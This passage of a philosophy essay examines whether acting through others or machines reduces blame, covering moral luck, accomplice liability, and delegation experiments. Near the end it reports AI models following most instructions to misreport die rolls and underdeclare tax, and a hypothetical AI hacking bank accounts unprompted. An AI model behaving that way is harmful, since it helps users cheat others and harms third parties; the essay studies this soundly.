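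Demirtas applies internalism to artificial intelligence. What an AI system does is at most a consequence of what people did, and people are not responsible for consequences, so no one is responsible for what it does. Demirtas accepts that this is a responsibility gap but denies that it is an objection to developing or using AI, for two reasons. First, the same gap exists for every consequence of what people do. If nobody is to blame for a death that an automated car causes, then nobody is to blame for a death that an ordinary car causes either, and few people would give up driving for that reason. Second, when AI causes harm, it can still be just to punish people, or to require them to account for what happened or make reparations. A company might owe compensation without being to blame, just as the man with the seizure might owe help.

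The first of these reasons is convincing if the argument for the gap is. It would be odd to object to one machine on grounds that apply equally to a hammer. But the gap exists only if people can't be to blame for consequences at all, and not merely if consequences make no difference to how much blame they deserve. Someone who agrees with Zimmerman can accept that the people who built a system deserve no more blame if it hurts someone than if it doesn't, and still say that they are to blame for the injury if they were reckless in building it.

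### Blame for the harm people cause

Almost everyone blames people for the harm they cause, and blames them more when the harm is worse. Courts usually punish murder more severely than attempted murder. We condemn a negligent driver who kills someone but hardly think about our own lapses of attention at the wheel. Anyone who holds that nobody is ever to blame for a death has to explain these judgments.

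Khoury explains this by treating consequences as evidence of a person's state of mind. Suppose a wedding guest fires a pistol at the ceiling to celebrate, and the ricochet kills the bride. Her death leads us to ask about his state of mind, and usually indicates that he was willing to put people in danger. If he then proves that an usher gave him the gun, told him it held blanks and asked him to fire it, we may stop blaming him, even though the consequence is the same. If the bullet had lodged in a beam instead, a guest with the same attitude would be just as much to blame, but we would probably never have asked about his state of mind.

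Something similar may explain why a driver who kills a child seems worse than one who was equally careless on an empty street. We know the first was careless enough to kill, but we may suspect the second would have braked in time for a child. Khoury also thinks the first driver may have reason to act and feel differently without being more to blame. He compares the drivers to two golfers who make identical swings but have to play different shots next because a gust of wind catches one of the balls.

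Some experimental evidence supports this. Khoury cites a study by LaBine and LaBine (1996), who described a therapist's treatment of a patient with violent thoughts. People were more likely to call the treatment negligent if they had been told that the patient later became violent, although the treatment was the same. It seems that we often use the outcome to judge what the person should have known. But this may not be the full explanation. Baron and Hershey found that outcomes affected judgements even when people had been told how likely each outcome was. Martin and Cushman (2016) think that hindsight cannot fully explain why judgements of blame and punishment depend more on outcomes than judgements of wrongness do. They suggest that punishment serves to teach people, which would give us a reason to respond to actual harm.

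Enoch and Guttel object that even a good explanation of why we believe in moral luck would not show that the belief is false, and that someone might explain away the opposite intuition just as easily. Khoury replies that nobody has yet offered an equally plausible explanation of that kind. On the question of degree, this puts the burden of proof on people like Hartman, since we have evidence that outcomes distort our view of how careless someone was. That evidence counts much less on the narrower question of scope, which is what someone is to blame for. Even if we had watched the wedding guest load the gun himself and knew everything about his carelessness, it would still be natural to say that the bride's death was his fault.

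### Two careless landlords

Colin and Derek each own a flat with a gas boiler that needs a new flue. They both hire Ray, who is cheap. Each asks him whether he is qualified to work with gas, gets an evasive answer and decides not to press him. Ray makes the same mistake in both flats, and carbon monoxide leaks into the bedroom of each. Colin's tenant is asleep there and suffers permanent brain damage. Derek's tenant is staying with her sister, and a meter reader finds the leak before she comes home.

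Khoury would say that both landlords are equally to blame for hiring Ray without finding out whether he could do the job safely, and that Colin is not to blame for the brain damage. The injury to Colin's tenant is a reason to look into how he chose Ray, and if nobody looks into Derek's choice, Derek will escape blame he deserves. Simkulet would agree, but would let us call Colin derivatively responsible for the injury as long as we don't think any worse of him for it. Zimmerman would say that Colin is to blame for more things than Derek but is no more blameworthy. Demirtas could add that Colin may owe his tenant a lot of money, since compensation does not have to follow blame. Hartman would say that Colin is more blameworthy than Derek.

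We could add a third landlord, Frank, who would have hired Ray in just the same way, but Ray was busy until March, so Frank hired a qualified engineer instead. On Zimmerman's view, Frank may be as blameworthy as the other two because of what he would have done. On Khoury's and Simkulet's views, there is no careless act of will to blame him for, although he was just as lucky.

Someone who denies that directness matters does not have to take sides about any of this. They would say that Colin and a landlord who fits the flue himself, knows just as little about gas and takes the same risk with the same result are equally to blame. Khoury would agree, since he thinks that neither man is to blame for the brain damage and that both were equally careless about the tenant's safety. Someone who denies that directness matters might disagree with Khoury about blame for the brain damage, but neither view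 gives Colin an excuse that the other landlord lacks. Even Hartman can agree that the two are equally to blame, if luck adds as much to the other landlord's blame as it does to Colin's.

Khoury's view does make directness matter in one way. If Agnes stabbed Walter with a clear head, Khoury would presumably blame her for the stabbing. If she took the frenzy pill instead, he would blame her only for taking it and not using the antidote. She could be equally to blame in both cases, but for different things, because in the second her control over the stabbing is indirect. That is a difference in scope, and it satisfies the definition of a normative category. Zimmerman gives scope no weight, so this difference would hardly matter to him even if it were real. Khoury thinks scope does matter, so he cannot dismiss it so easily. But the difference does not help Colin. Khoury draws the line between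 what people will and what happens as a result, and a badly fitted flue is a result whether Colin or Ray fits it.

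## Responsibility for what another person freely does

The courier who took Agnes's poisoned bottle to her uncle did not know what was in it, and Ray did not mean to leave the flue leaking, so neither of them chose the harm. Suppose instead that Agnes tells the courier everything and he agrees to deliver the poison for a fee. He could refuse, or throw the bottle in a river on the way to Walter's house. If causing a harm indirectly can ever make someone less to blame, it seems most likely to do so when the harm depends on another person's free choice, like the courier's.

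### The rule about intervening choices

Anglo-American criminal law generally holds that another person's "free, deliberate and informed" act breaks the causal connection between the first person's act and the result (H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, quoted in Kaiserman's *Against Accomplice Liability*, 2021). Suppose someone lights the fuse of a bomb outside a house and leaves. The wind blows out the fuse, but a passing arsonist relights it, and the bomb kills the owner. Under this rule, the bomber is not guilty of murder, even though the owner would be alive if the bomber had stayed at home.

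The legal scholar Glanville Williams gives a version of what Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, calls the autonomy doctrine. In this version, a second person replaces the first "as the responsible actor" if the second is an adult of sound mind who knows what he is doing and the first has not put him under pressure.

Supporters give several reasons for the rule. Some philosophers think that nothing outside a person can cause a truly free action, so one person cannot have caused what another freely did. Others argue that it is fair for people to answer only for their own conduct. A practical reason is that other people's choices are hard to predict and control.

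The bomb case seems to support the rule, but we could be reacting to the fact that the bomber's plan had already failed when the arsonist happened to come by. If a spark from a passing train had relit the fuse, we might hesitate just as much to say that the bomber murdered the owner. A better test would be a plan that depends on someone else's free choice and works as intended.

### Stringer, Omar and Mouzone

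Blomberg's main example, which borrows its characters from the television series *The Wire*, is a test of this kind. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the man Omar loved, but Omar believes the man fell from a balcony by accident. Stringer knows Omar well enough to estimate an eight in ten chance that Omar will kill Mouzone if he learns the truth, so he tells him. Omar wants revenge but could resist the desire. He freely decides to kill Mouzone, tracks him down and shoots him.

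In the comparison case, Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, again with an eight in ten chance of success. Blomberg argues that Stringer can be fully to blame for the killing in both cases. "Fully" means that he has no excuse and that his blame is in proportion to the harm he intended and foresaw. It does not mean that he alone is to blame, because Omar is fully to blame too.

The argument begins with what Stringer directly controls. When he shoots Mouzone, this is the movement of a finger, and when he talks to Omar, it is the movement of his lips and tongue. Each movement is wrong because of what he means it to bring about. Blomberg then proposes a principle for extending blame to results. If a person is to blame for an act partly because she intended and foresaw that it would probably lead to some outcome, and it does so in roughly the way she expected, she is also to blame for the outcome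 and for bringing it about. Stringer meets this condition in both cases. (The bomber does not clearly meet it, because the fuse went out and a stranger relit it.)

Someone who accepts the principle for guns needs a reason to reject it for people, since Stringer lacks direct control over Mouzone's death in either case.

Blomberg assumes that people can be to blame for results. Khoury's view would not help Stringer either, since he tries to bring about Mouzone's death in both cases.

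Stringer and Omar may still deserve different amounts of blame. Each deserves blame for the attitudes that his own part in the killing expresses. If Omar kills Mouzone with a brutality that Stringer had no reason to expect, the brutality counts only against Omar. If Stringer expected and wanted the brutality, it counts against him too.

Unlike Stringer, most people who delegate do not intend any harm. Blomberg thinks that a reckless or negligent person can also be to blame for what someone else freely does, though less than fully. In an example from Holly Smith, a doctor fails to tell a colleague that the usual treatment for premature babies has a harmful side effect. The colleague uses it and a baby suffers. Blomberg holds that the doctor is to blame for the colleague's use of the treatment as well as for the harm. Ruth's failure to ask her son about the tablets is much closer to the doctor's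 failure than to anything Stringer did.

### Objections to the comparison

Blomberg argues that Stringer could have caused Omar's free action. If nothing could cause a free action, it would be hard to make sense of asking a stranger for directions and getting an answer. Blomberg also argues that an outcome can depend on a free choice and still have an earlier cause. Suppose Stringer had poisoned Mouzone's food and Omar had the only antidote. It would be up to Omar whether the poison killed Mouzone, but if Omar withheld the antidote, Stringer's poison would still be a cause of the death. Similarly, the news could be a cause of the killing even though it was up to Omar whether it led to one. Stringer only needed to judge correctly that the killing was likely, not to make it inevitable.

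Another objection is that a causal link through another person is too fragile. Omar might have seen a police car outside Mouzone's house and gone home. Fred Dretske and Marius Usher think that an agent's control over a result must hold across a range of circumstances. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias hold that people are responsible only for results of which they are the most robust cause. On their view, that cause would usually be Omar's intention, not Stringer's.

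Blomberg replies that some people are very predictable, and that a fragile process doesn't excuse anyone who correctly foresees how it will turn out. A murderer who killed his victims with elaborate Rube Goldberg machines would depend on dozens of steps going right, but nobody would excuse him on the grounds that one of them might have failed. Blomberg also discusses Mele's character Diana, who designs a zygote so that the adult it becomes will perform a certain act thirty years later. She is a less useful example than the murderer because she has almost perfect knowledge of the future, which no real delegator has.

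Perhaps Stringer is responsible for the killing only in a "second-class way", Mele's phrase for a drunk driver's derivative responsibility. The phrase could imply that the driver is less to blame, although Mele has told Blomberg that he did not intend this. Blomberg answers that if the driver is less to blame than a murderer, it is because he was reckless and had no wish to kill. If he had got drunk in order to run people over, he would have no more excuse than Agnes had when she took the frenzy pill.

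The hardest feature of the case is that Stringer only told the truth. Blomberg therefore adds two variations. In one, Stringer runs a criminal gang and orders a subordinate, Roland, to kill Mouzone. In the other, Omar's partner died by accident, and Stringer fakes evidence that Mouzone murdered him. Most people would blame Stringer for the killing in both. A German court could even convict both him and the gunman as perpetrators of the same murder. But Blomberg believes that if Stringer tells the truth, he commits no crime under any legal system Blomberg knows of.

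Stringer certainly wrongs Omar by lying to him, but he might not wrong him by telling the truth, since Omar may have a right to know how his partner died. Our question, though, is about the wrong to Mouzone. If Stringer can predict Omar's reaction equally well in both cases and wants the same result, it is hard to see how telling the truth would make him less to blame for Mouzone's death.

Suppose Omar's sister tells him instead, because she thinks he deserves to know, although she dreads what he might do. Her words lead to the killing in the same way as Stringer's did, but we would judge her much less harshly. This suggests that Stringer's purpose matters, rather than how his words led to the killing. Blomberg allows that the autonomy doctrine may still be good legal policy, because a court can seldom be sure what someone like Stringer foresaw.

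### Principals and accomplices

The legal philosopher John Gardner offers a better reason to think that Omar's choice matters. On his account, a principal commits a wrong, while an accomplice contributes to a wrong that someone else commits. Gardner accepts that a person who hires a gunman causes the victim's death, but denies that she *kills* the victim. To kill, in his sense, is to cause a death other than by contributing to someone else's killing. Omar therefore commits the wrong of killing Mouzone, and Stringer commits the different wrong of getting Omar to kill him.

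Some wrongs clearly work like this. Kaiserman gives the example of encouraging a married man with amnesia to marry again. The encourager may be doing something wicked, but she is not a bigamist. Killing is a less clear case. Ramón Mercader killed Trotsky with an ice axe, but as Blomberg points out, many people would say that Stalin killed Trotsky. Blomberg does not need to settle this, since Stringer can be to blame for a killing whether or not the word "killed" applies to him.

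Gardner thinks the distinction reflects something basic about acting for reasons. Blomberg quotes him as saying that "My actions are mine to justify or excuse", and the same holds for you. Since my actions include my contributions to yours, I may have to answer for what you do, but only through my own contribution. Gardner calls our relationship to our own actions direct and to other people's actions indirect.

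Directness can change what someone is to blame for, since Omar is to blame for killing and Stringer for procuring a killing. By the test used so far, that is a difference in scope and so a normative one. But it is a difference between wrongs, and it does not show that directness is a category of responsibility. Theft and fraud are also different wrongs, and nobody infers that thieves and fraudsters have different kinds of responsibility.

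The distinction between principals and accomplices also differs from the one between direct and indirect control. Agnes is a principal even if she uses the timer. Under the innocent agent rule, the law would also treat her as the killer if she used the unwitting courier. She might become an accomplice only if the courier knows about the poison and agrees to deliver it.

Even then, Gardner's account doesn't imply that she is less to blame. He was inclined to think that, other things being equal, we should care as much about other people's wrongs as about our own. English law distinguishes an accomplice to murder from the murderer, but both receive the same mandatory life sentence.

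Kaiserman finds that penalty unjust, and makes a more direct case for blaming accomplices less. In *Gun Trader*, a dealer sells a gun to a man she knows plans to kill someone, although she doesn't particularly want the victim to die. The sale was not enough to cause the death, because the buyer could have lost the gun or changed his mind. It contributed only together with other things, such as his determination to kill. Pulling the trigger, by contrast, was enough by itself, given the circumstances. Kaiserman concludes that the dealer is *partially* responsible, to a degree that depends on how much the sale contributed.

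This explains why minor helpers seem much less to blame. American courts have held people guilty of theft for holding a thief's baby while he robbed a till, and of making illegal liquor for bringing the distiller his lunch. Kaiserman also cites a 2010 report in which nearly 80 per cent of people thought murder charges inappropriate for those who help or encourage others to kill.

The explanation is less convincing for Stringer. To say that a shot was enough to cause a death, we must take for granted that the gun worked and the victim did not duck. Kaiserman acknowledges this and provisionally assumes that the law takes such facts for granted, but not facts about what the gunman will decide. But Stringer's words were as likely to result in Mouzone's death as his bullet was. If we may take a reliable gun for granted, we need a reason not to do the same with Omar's reliable thirst for revenge.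 Saying that Omar is a free agent would assume what the argument is meant to show.

### The order to shoot at the Berlin Wall

Another excuse people in organizations often have is that someone else would have done the same thing. *Difference-making and the control relation that grounds responsibility in hierarchical groups* (Himmelreich 2023) begins with Chris Gueffroy, who was twenty when he approached the Berlin Wall in February 1989. He had heard a false rumour that East Germany had suspended its order to shoot people who tried to cross. He became the last person border guards shot at the Wall. Courts later convicted soldiers and party leaders of manslaughter and murder.

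Himmelreich wants to explain what kind of control makes both the leaders and the soldiers responsible. In his simplified version, a commander, Anne, orders her soldiers to shoot an innocent man, Collin. Collin happens to pass Bert's post first, and Bert shoots him. Bert faces only mild punishment for disobeying, so he has no real excuse, but if he had refused, another soldier would have fired.

Himmelreich says that a person makes a difference to an outcome if it would not have happened without her intention and, given her intention, it would still have happened in slightly different circumstances. Anne makes a difference to whether anyone shoots Collin. Bert does not, but he makes a difference to whether *he* is the one who shoots Collin. If another officer was ready to give the order in Anne's place, then Anne is in a similar position to Bert, and makes a difference to whether Collin dies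 on *her* order.

One might object that Bert seems blameworthy for a man's death, not just for being the one who fired. Himmelreich replies that the difference Bert made helps explain why he is responsible, but need not be what he is responsible for.

The second condition also explains why responsibility doesn't spread to everyone whose actions lead to a harm. Edward sharpens Giulia's kitchen knives, and although he foresees that she might cut herself, he is not responsible when she does. She would not have cut herself if he had left the knives blunt, but sharpening them does not reliably lead to an injury. Strictly applied, this condition might excuse Stringer, whose words had only an eight in ten chance of working. But his shot had the same chance, so the condition would excuse him there too. (Himmelreich suggests extending the account to allow for outcomes that are only likely.)

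On this account, people higher up are sometimes more responsible than those who carry out their orders. The Jerusalem court that sentenced Adolf Eichmann in 1961 said that, in general, "the degree of responsibility increases" with distance from the person who uses the weapon. Commanders in the Berlin Wall cases also received longer sentences than soldiers. Himmelreich explains this by arguing that Anne controls whether there is a shooting at all, while Bert controls only a detail of how it happens. Christopher Kutz instead argues that superiors are more responsible because they intend the whole project, while subordinates intend only their part in it.

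On either explanation, distance itself does not add to anyone's blame. If Anne shot Collin herself instead of giving the order, she would have decided just as much and would seem just as much to blame. An officer might also pass Anne's order to Bert word for word, knowing that she would otherwise give it to Bert herself. He would be further from the shooting than Bert, but it would be odd to think him more to blame for that reason.

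Himmelreich also says that responsibility does not always rise with rank. Suppose a mafia boss tells her men to "get rid of" Collin. They could obey by frightening him into leaving town. If they torture him to death instead, they may be more responsible than she is. Also, commanders often know less than soldiers about what is happening on the ground.

### Roles that attract or shelter people from blame

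Nobody in a large organization can check everything, so not knowing some things is often part of the job. Ludwig (2025) explains how this affects blame in *Responsibility Magnets and Shelters in Institutional Action*. Some roles are "responsibility magnets", which attract blame for what the institution does, and others are "responsibility shelters", which protect the people in them from blame, at least provisionally.

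Adrian carefully chooses Blair to manage his money and gives her a power of attorney. Without his knowledge, she invests the money in a protection racket. Legally, Adrian has invested in the racket, but Blair is to blame, because he trusted her to act for him within the limits of morality and she accepted that trust. In another case, Caden tells his spokesperson, Drew, to make a statement that he knows is false and has reason to think will lead to political violence. Drew has no way of knowing this. Her words set off the violence, but Caden is to blame.

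A person's role can therefore free them from blame whether they enabled the harmful act or carried it out. Adrian gave Blair her authority, but Blair is to blame for the harmful act she carried out. Drew also carried out a harmful act, but he did so on Caden's instructions, and Caden is to blame. These judgements would be hard to explain if directness decided who was to blame.

Both shelters have conditions. According to Ludwig, people who follow instructions are sheltered only if they are entitled to rely on whoever gives the instructions and have no information that makes the danger reasonably obvious. People who delegate are sheltered only if they have given proper directions and have good grounds for relying on the other person. If they learn that something is going wrong, they must use whatever authority they have to stop it. Ruth would lose her shelter if she ignored her son's earlier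 lapses, and Bert never has any, because he knows he is shooting an innocent man.

Ludwig's account is about institutions that people can reasonably expect to respect moral limits, so it gives little protection to members of an institution with immoral purposes. The account also covers people whose job is to check on others. If a company appoints an obviously unfit manager who then causes harm, the people who approved the appointment may share the blame, though the manager is no less to blame.

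### Whether blame is a fixed quantity

Blomberg rejects the "pie model" of blame, which holds that each harm has a fixed amount to share out, so any blame one person bears leaves less for the others. Under that model, Omar's free choice would reduce Stringer's blame, and Agnes would be less to blame if she found a courier who knew what he was doing.

Ludwig's example of ten men who beat someone to death shows what is wrong with the pie model. Each man strikes an equal blow, and all ten blows are needed to kill the victim. On the pie model, each man would be to blame for a tenth of a death. It is unclear what that means, and a murderer could reduce his blame by recruiting more accomplices. Ludwig concludes that each man is as responsible as if he had killed the victim alone, because each intended the victim to die and did his part to bring it about.

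Even on Kaiserman's view, blame is not a fixed quantity. In *Gun Trader*, the man who pulled the trigger caused the death, and the dealer is also partially responsible, but her share does not reduce his.

Being angry with Ray does not give Colin's injured tenant any less reason to be angry with Colin. The pie model may seem natural because compensation often does work that way. If the tenant is owed a certain sum, whatever Ray pays reduces what Colin has to pay.

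Another person's involvement can also change facts that do affect blame. When Stringer lies to Omar, Omar may be less to blame than if he had known the truth, because he acts on a false belief that Stringer gave him. Omar's being less to blame does not make Stringer more to blame for the killing, since Stringer was already fully to blame for it in the case where he told the truth. If the lie makes Stringer worse, it is because he has also wronged Omar.

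So when Agnes's courier learns what is in the bottle and delivers it anyway, he is to blame for his part in the murder, and she is as much to blame as before. She may even be worse, if she tempted a decent man into it. It is misleading to say that blame *shifts* from her to him.

If Ruth's son had withheld the tablet because he hated the dog, he would be far more to blame than he was for forgetting. Ruth would probably be less to blame, because most parents do not expect that kind of cruelty. But if he had told her on Wednesday that he hoped the dog would die, and she still left him in charge, she would be more to blame than if he had been forgetful.

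## How observers blame people who delegate

The argument that directness makes no difference to blame has relied on judgements about invented cases, such as Agnes's three poisonings. Economists and psychologists have collected similar judgements from thousands of people. They often find that people judge someone less harshly for causing harm through another person.

### Paying someone back for an unfair choice

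In *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), students in Zurich played a game for money in groups of four. Player A has to divide 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. The fair split gives everyone 5 points. The unfair split gives 9 points each to A and a second player, B, and 1 point each to two receivers. A can choose a split or leave the choice to B, who cannot refuse it or pass it on.

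One receiver, picked at random, can then give up a point to take up to seven points from the other players, divided in any way. All the receivers say in advance what they would do in each situation, so the same people judge A for choosing directly and for delegating. In the main version, which had 144 participants, they took these amounts on average:

| What happened | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
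|---|---|---|
| A chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated and B chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A delegated and B chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| A chose the fair split | 0.19 | 0.15 |

By delegating, A avoided more than two thirds of the punishment for an unfair split, and B received most of it instead. A was still punished somewhat. Bartling and Fischbacher point out that A could have guaranteed a fair split, while B could not when A chose unfairly.

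Players seemed to understand this. When the receivers could not punish, 17 per cent of As delegated, compared with 56 per cent when the receivers could. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, with an expected 5.93 points after punishment, against 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. In a version with ten rounds, the receivers did not become harsher towards delegators, and As delegated more often as the game went on.

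These figures do not yet show that people excuse delegators for being indirect, because delegating was also less likely to harm the receivers. An A who chose the unfair split made sure that the receivers would lose out, while an A who left the choice to B took about a 40 per cent risk of it, since that was the share of Bs who chose unfairly. Someone who takes that risk may well deserve less blame than someone who makes the harm certain.

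The limit of seven points also complicates the comparison. When A chose unfairly, 29 of the 71 receivers whose answers were recorded took all seven points from A. They could not have taken another seven from B, even if they thought both were fully to blame. So the rules partly force receivers to treat blame as a fixed quantity, an idea that Blomberg and Ludwig reject.

Another version, which addresses the difference in risk, let A delegate only to a die that everyone knew had a 40 per cent chance of producing the unfair split. When it did, A lost 2.98 points, less than the 4.64 for choosing unfairly but more than twice what A lost when a human delegate was unfair. People's expectations of human delegates cannot explain this, because a separate group asked by Bartling and Fischbacher guessed on average that 34 per cent of Bs would be unfair, which is close to 40. Delegators seem to be punished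 less partly because there is another person to punish.

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) report in *Hiding Behind Machines* that delegators can avoid some punishment even when the delegate is effectively powerless, or when the decision to delegate rules out a moral outcome. In the second case, delegators cannot say they were leaving room for someone to do the right thing.

### Predicting punishment and measuring responsibility

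Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a formula that predicts how much each player loses. It divides responsibility according to how much each player's choice raised the probability of the unfair split, starting from the observer's estimate before anyone acted. If the observer expected a 30 per cent chance, A's delegating raised it to 40 per cent and B's choice raised it to 100, then A is responsible for 10 of the 70 points of increase, or one seventh, and B for the rest. If the unfair split does not happen, nobody is responsible.

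The formula accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in punishment. A measure of the unkindness of each player's choice accounted for 29 per cent, a measure of the inequality of the result for 21 per cent, and the product of the two for 37 per cent.

As an account of what people deserve, however, the formula oddly makes a man with a reputation for ruthlessness less responsible for the same act. Once Stringer told Omar the news, the chance that Omar would kill Mouzone was 80 per cent. Suppose there was no chance of the killing otherwise, and observers had thought it only 10 per cent likely that Stringer would tell him. The expected chance of a killing was then 8 per cent, and Stringer is responsible for 72 of the 92 points of increase, or 78 per cent. If observers had been 90 per cent sure that Stringer would tell him, the expected chance would already have been 72 per cent, and Stringer's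 share would fall to 29 per cent. Bartling and Fischbacher do not offer the formula as a full account of responsibility, and it could predict punishment very well without being one.

### Harm through another company

Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009), in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, took their main example from the drug industry. In 2005 Merck sold the rights to two cancer drugs to a smaller company, Ovation, but kept making the drugs. Ovation raised the price, and some patients' monthly costs went from $160 to $1,100.

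In Paharia and colleagues' first experiment, one group read about a company that raised the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill. Another group read about a company that sold the rights to a smaller firm, which raised the price to $15. The first group rated the company's behaviour 6.85 and the second rated it 5.05, on a scale from 1 to 10 for how unethical it was. A third group read both stories and thought selling the rights was worse. The researchers found the same reversal with stories about toxic land and a polluting power station.

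The reversal does not show that people stop caring about indirectness when they compare cases, because the indirect company's patients also ended up paying more. So Paharia and colleagues ran a better-matched test in which the price always rose to $9. They gave 518 people one version each, then asked 43 others to rate all four:

| What the first company did | Rating when read alone | Rating when compared |
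|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sold the rights | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Sold the rights, knowing the price would rise | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Paid another company to sell the drug at $9 | 6.62 | 5.76 |

People who read only one version were more lenient towards the first company whenever it acted through another company, even if it knew about the price rise and had arranged it by contract. People who compared the versions were lenient only when the story left unclear what the company knew. When they learned that it had expected the rise, they rated it about the same as a company that raised the price itself, although a group of 43 is too small to rule out a slight difference.

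### Selling the right to be unfair

The leniency doesn't always disappear when people judge both kinds of case. In *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, Coffman (2011) had people play a game in which the first player could split $10 with a poorer player or sell the right to split it to an intermediary. The price came out of the $10, so a first player who sold for $10 left nothing for the intermediary to share. A fourth player could then reduce the first player's earnings.

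Each of the 64 participants took a turn as the punisher and judged both direct and indirect cases. On average, they took $5.22 from a first player who kept all $10 and $4.30 from one who sold for $10. In both cases, the first player gets $10, the poorer player gets nothing, and no one else can change that, so the two cases are much closer to a matched pair than those in the game with player B. The gap was smaller for less greedy choices and almost vanished when the first player took $7. Coffman also ran a smaller version called the Reflection Treatment, and people still punished the first player less for selling.

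Perhaps the punishers never compared the two matching cases. They had 27 situations to consider, and they had to decide how much money to take away rather than rate how unethical a company was. Bartling and Fischbacher's receivers also judged both direct and delegated choices, and they were far more lenient toward delegators. Having the same person judge both cases may therefore not be enough to remove the leniency, and the person may also need to notice that the cases match.

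The framing of the selfish act also matters. In another version, the act was taking money rather than keeping it, and Coffman found no reliable difference between a first player who took the money and one who let an intermediary take it. In a third version, which also involved taking, the intermediary had to hand over a set amount, and the difference returned for the greediest choices. If people believed that acting through others was less bad in itself, we would expect the difference to appear more consistently. However, these versions had few participants and could easily have missed a small effect.

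### How people behave when machines can do it for them

If people expect less blame for what they delegate, or blame themselves less for it, they may be more willing to delegate things they should not do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this in 13 experiments. In the first, 597 people saw ten die rolls in private and earned between one and six cents for each, depending on the number reported, so a false report could earn them more. Some reported the numbers themselves, and others had to leave the reporting to a machine.

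About 95 per cent of those who reported the numbers themselves were honest, compared with about 75 per cent of those who had to write the machine an exact rule for each number. About half of those who chose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from were honest, as were about 15 per cent of those who only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did were honest at almost the same rates as in the first.

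Ignorance is unlikely to explain much of this. When Köbis and colleagues showed the sets of examples to other people, the most common prediction of what the machine would do was correct for each set. Köbis and colleagues suggest instead that it is easier to cheat when you don't have to say how. A dial with "maximize profit" at one end may also make profit seem like a legitimate aim. Someone who knows that the machine will lie and sets the dial to profit is much like Agnes setting her timer. They may feel better than if they had told the lie themselves, but it is hard to see why this would make them less to blame.

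In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or an AI model. In the die task, about a quarter of the 390 people's instructions asked for some cheating. There was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked human agents to. In a tax task, where the tax went to the Red Cross, participants told machines to declare slightly less of their income, 82.9 per cent on average compared with 85.0 per cent for human agents.

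The larger difference was in how often the agents obeyed. Human agents followed only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four AI models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed about 95 per cent in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. But the difference matters to blame whatever the current rates are, because if you ask someone to cheat and expect them to refuse, you take a smaller risk of causing harm than if you expect them to obey.

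People also delegate when they have nothing to gain from it. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked participants to choose between a donation to buy one child a mosquito net and a slightly larger donation to give seven children vitamin A. In the first of two experiments, 17 per cent delegated the choice when the delegate was an AI, and 6.75 per cent when it was another participant. In the second, much larger experiment, the figures were 27.8 and 18.3 per cent.

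Those who delegated said they felt less responsible, especially if they had delegated to an AI. Delegating may not have caused this, since people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate. There is better evidence that they were looking for a justification. Hüholt and Szech randomly told some participants that their choice could lead to a real donation and others that it was hypothetical. Participants whose choice could have real consequences thought more highly of AI's moral abilities when the delegate was an AI, but having a real choice made no difference when the delegate was a human.

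### Blame for people who delegate to machines

The newest experiments do not agree on whether people who delegate to machines get less blame, partly because they ask about different things.

In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026) let 300 observers see how strongly someone had told a person or an AI to put profit before accuracy. The observers could pay to report the instruction, which took away the delegator's gain and gave it to a charity. They reported worse instructions more often, but equally often whether the instructions went to a human or an AI. So when people can see exactly what a delegator asked for, they seem to respond to that. Some may only have wanted to help the charity, though, so reporting is an imperfect measure of blame.

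In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants could pay to punish people who had behaved selfishly after taking advice. They punished people who had followed a human's advice no less than those who had followed an AI's.

Feier and colleagues, by contrast, found that people were more lenient when the delegate was a machine. They asked 149 people to solve logic puzzles, then to decide whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine how much someone else earned. The delegate was either another participant or an algorithm that made mistakes as often as the participants did. Those affected could add or take away up to 40 units of the decision-maker's pay. When the answer was wrong, they gave an average of 8.53 units to people who had relied on their own work and 12.96 to people who had relied on the algorithm. When the available delegate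 was human, the averages were 7.29 for people who had relied on their own work and 8.26 for those who had delegated, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is weak evidence that delegating to a machine protects people from blame better than delegating to a person does. The result for the algorithm was barely statistically significant, and Feier and colleagues tested each difference separately without testing whether one was larger than the other. The delegators had also done nothing selfish and had no reason to think the algorithm was worse than they were, so leniency toward them is different from leniency toward someone who turns a dial to "maximize profit".

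*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) shows how much the blame people assign to a user depends on the user's instructions. In one version of a bank hacking scenario, a user tells an AI to make money by hacking bank accounts. In another, the user only tells it to make money, and the AI decides to hack the accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the user's blame at 86.7 in the first version and 49.7 in the second. The AI carries out the hacking in both versions, so the user's control over the theft is indirect either way, and the obvious difference is that only the first user asked for a crime.

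Working with a machine can also make people seem *more* responsible. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) described bank employees who processed loans with either an AI or a human colleague. Something went wrong, such as discrimination against applicants, and it was unclear who had caused it. Across four studies with about 1,800 people, participants rated the employee 7 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the colleague was an AI, even when they had to imagine being the employee. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to the belief that an AI has less autonomy. The result does not contradict the leniency that Feier and colleagues found, because these employees shared the task with the AI instead of handing it over.

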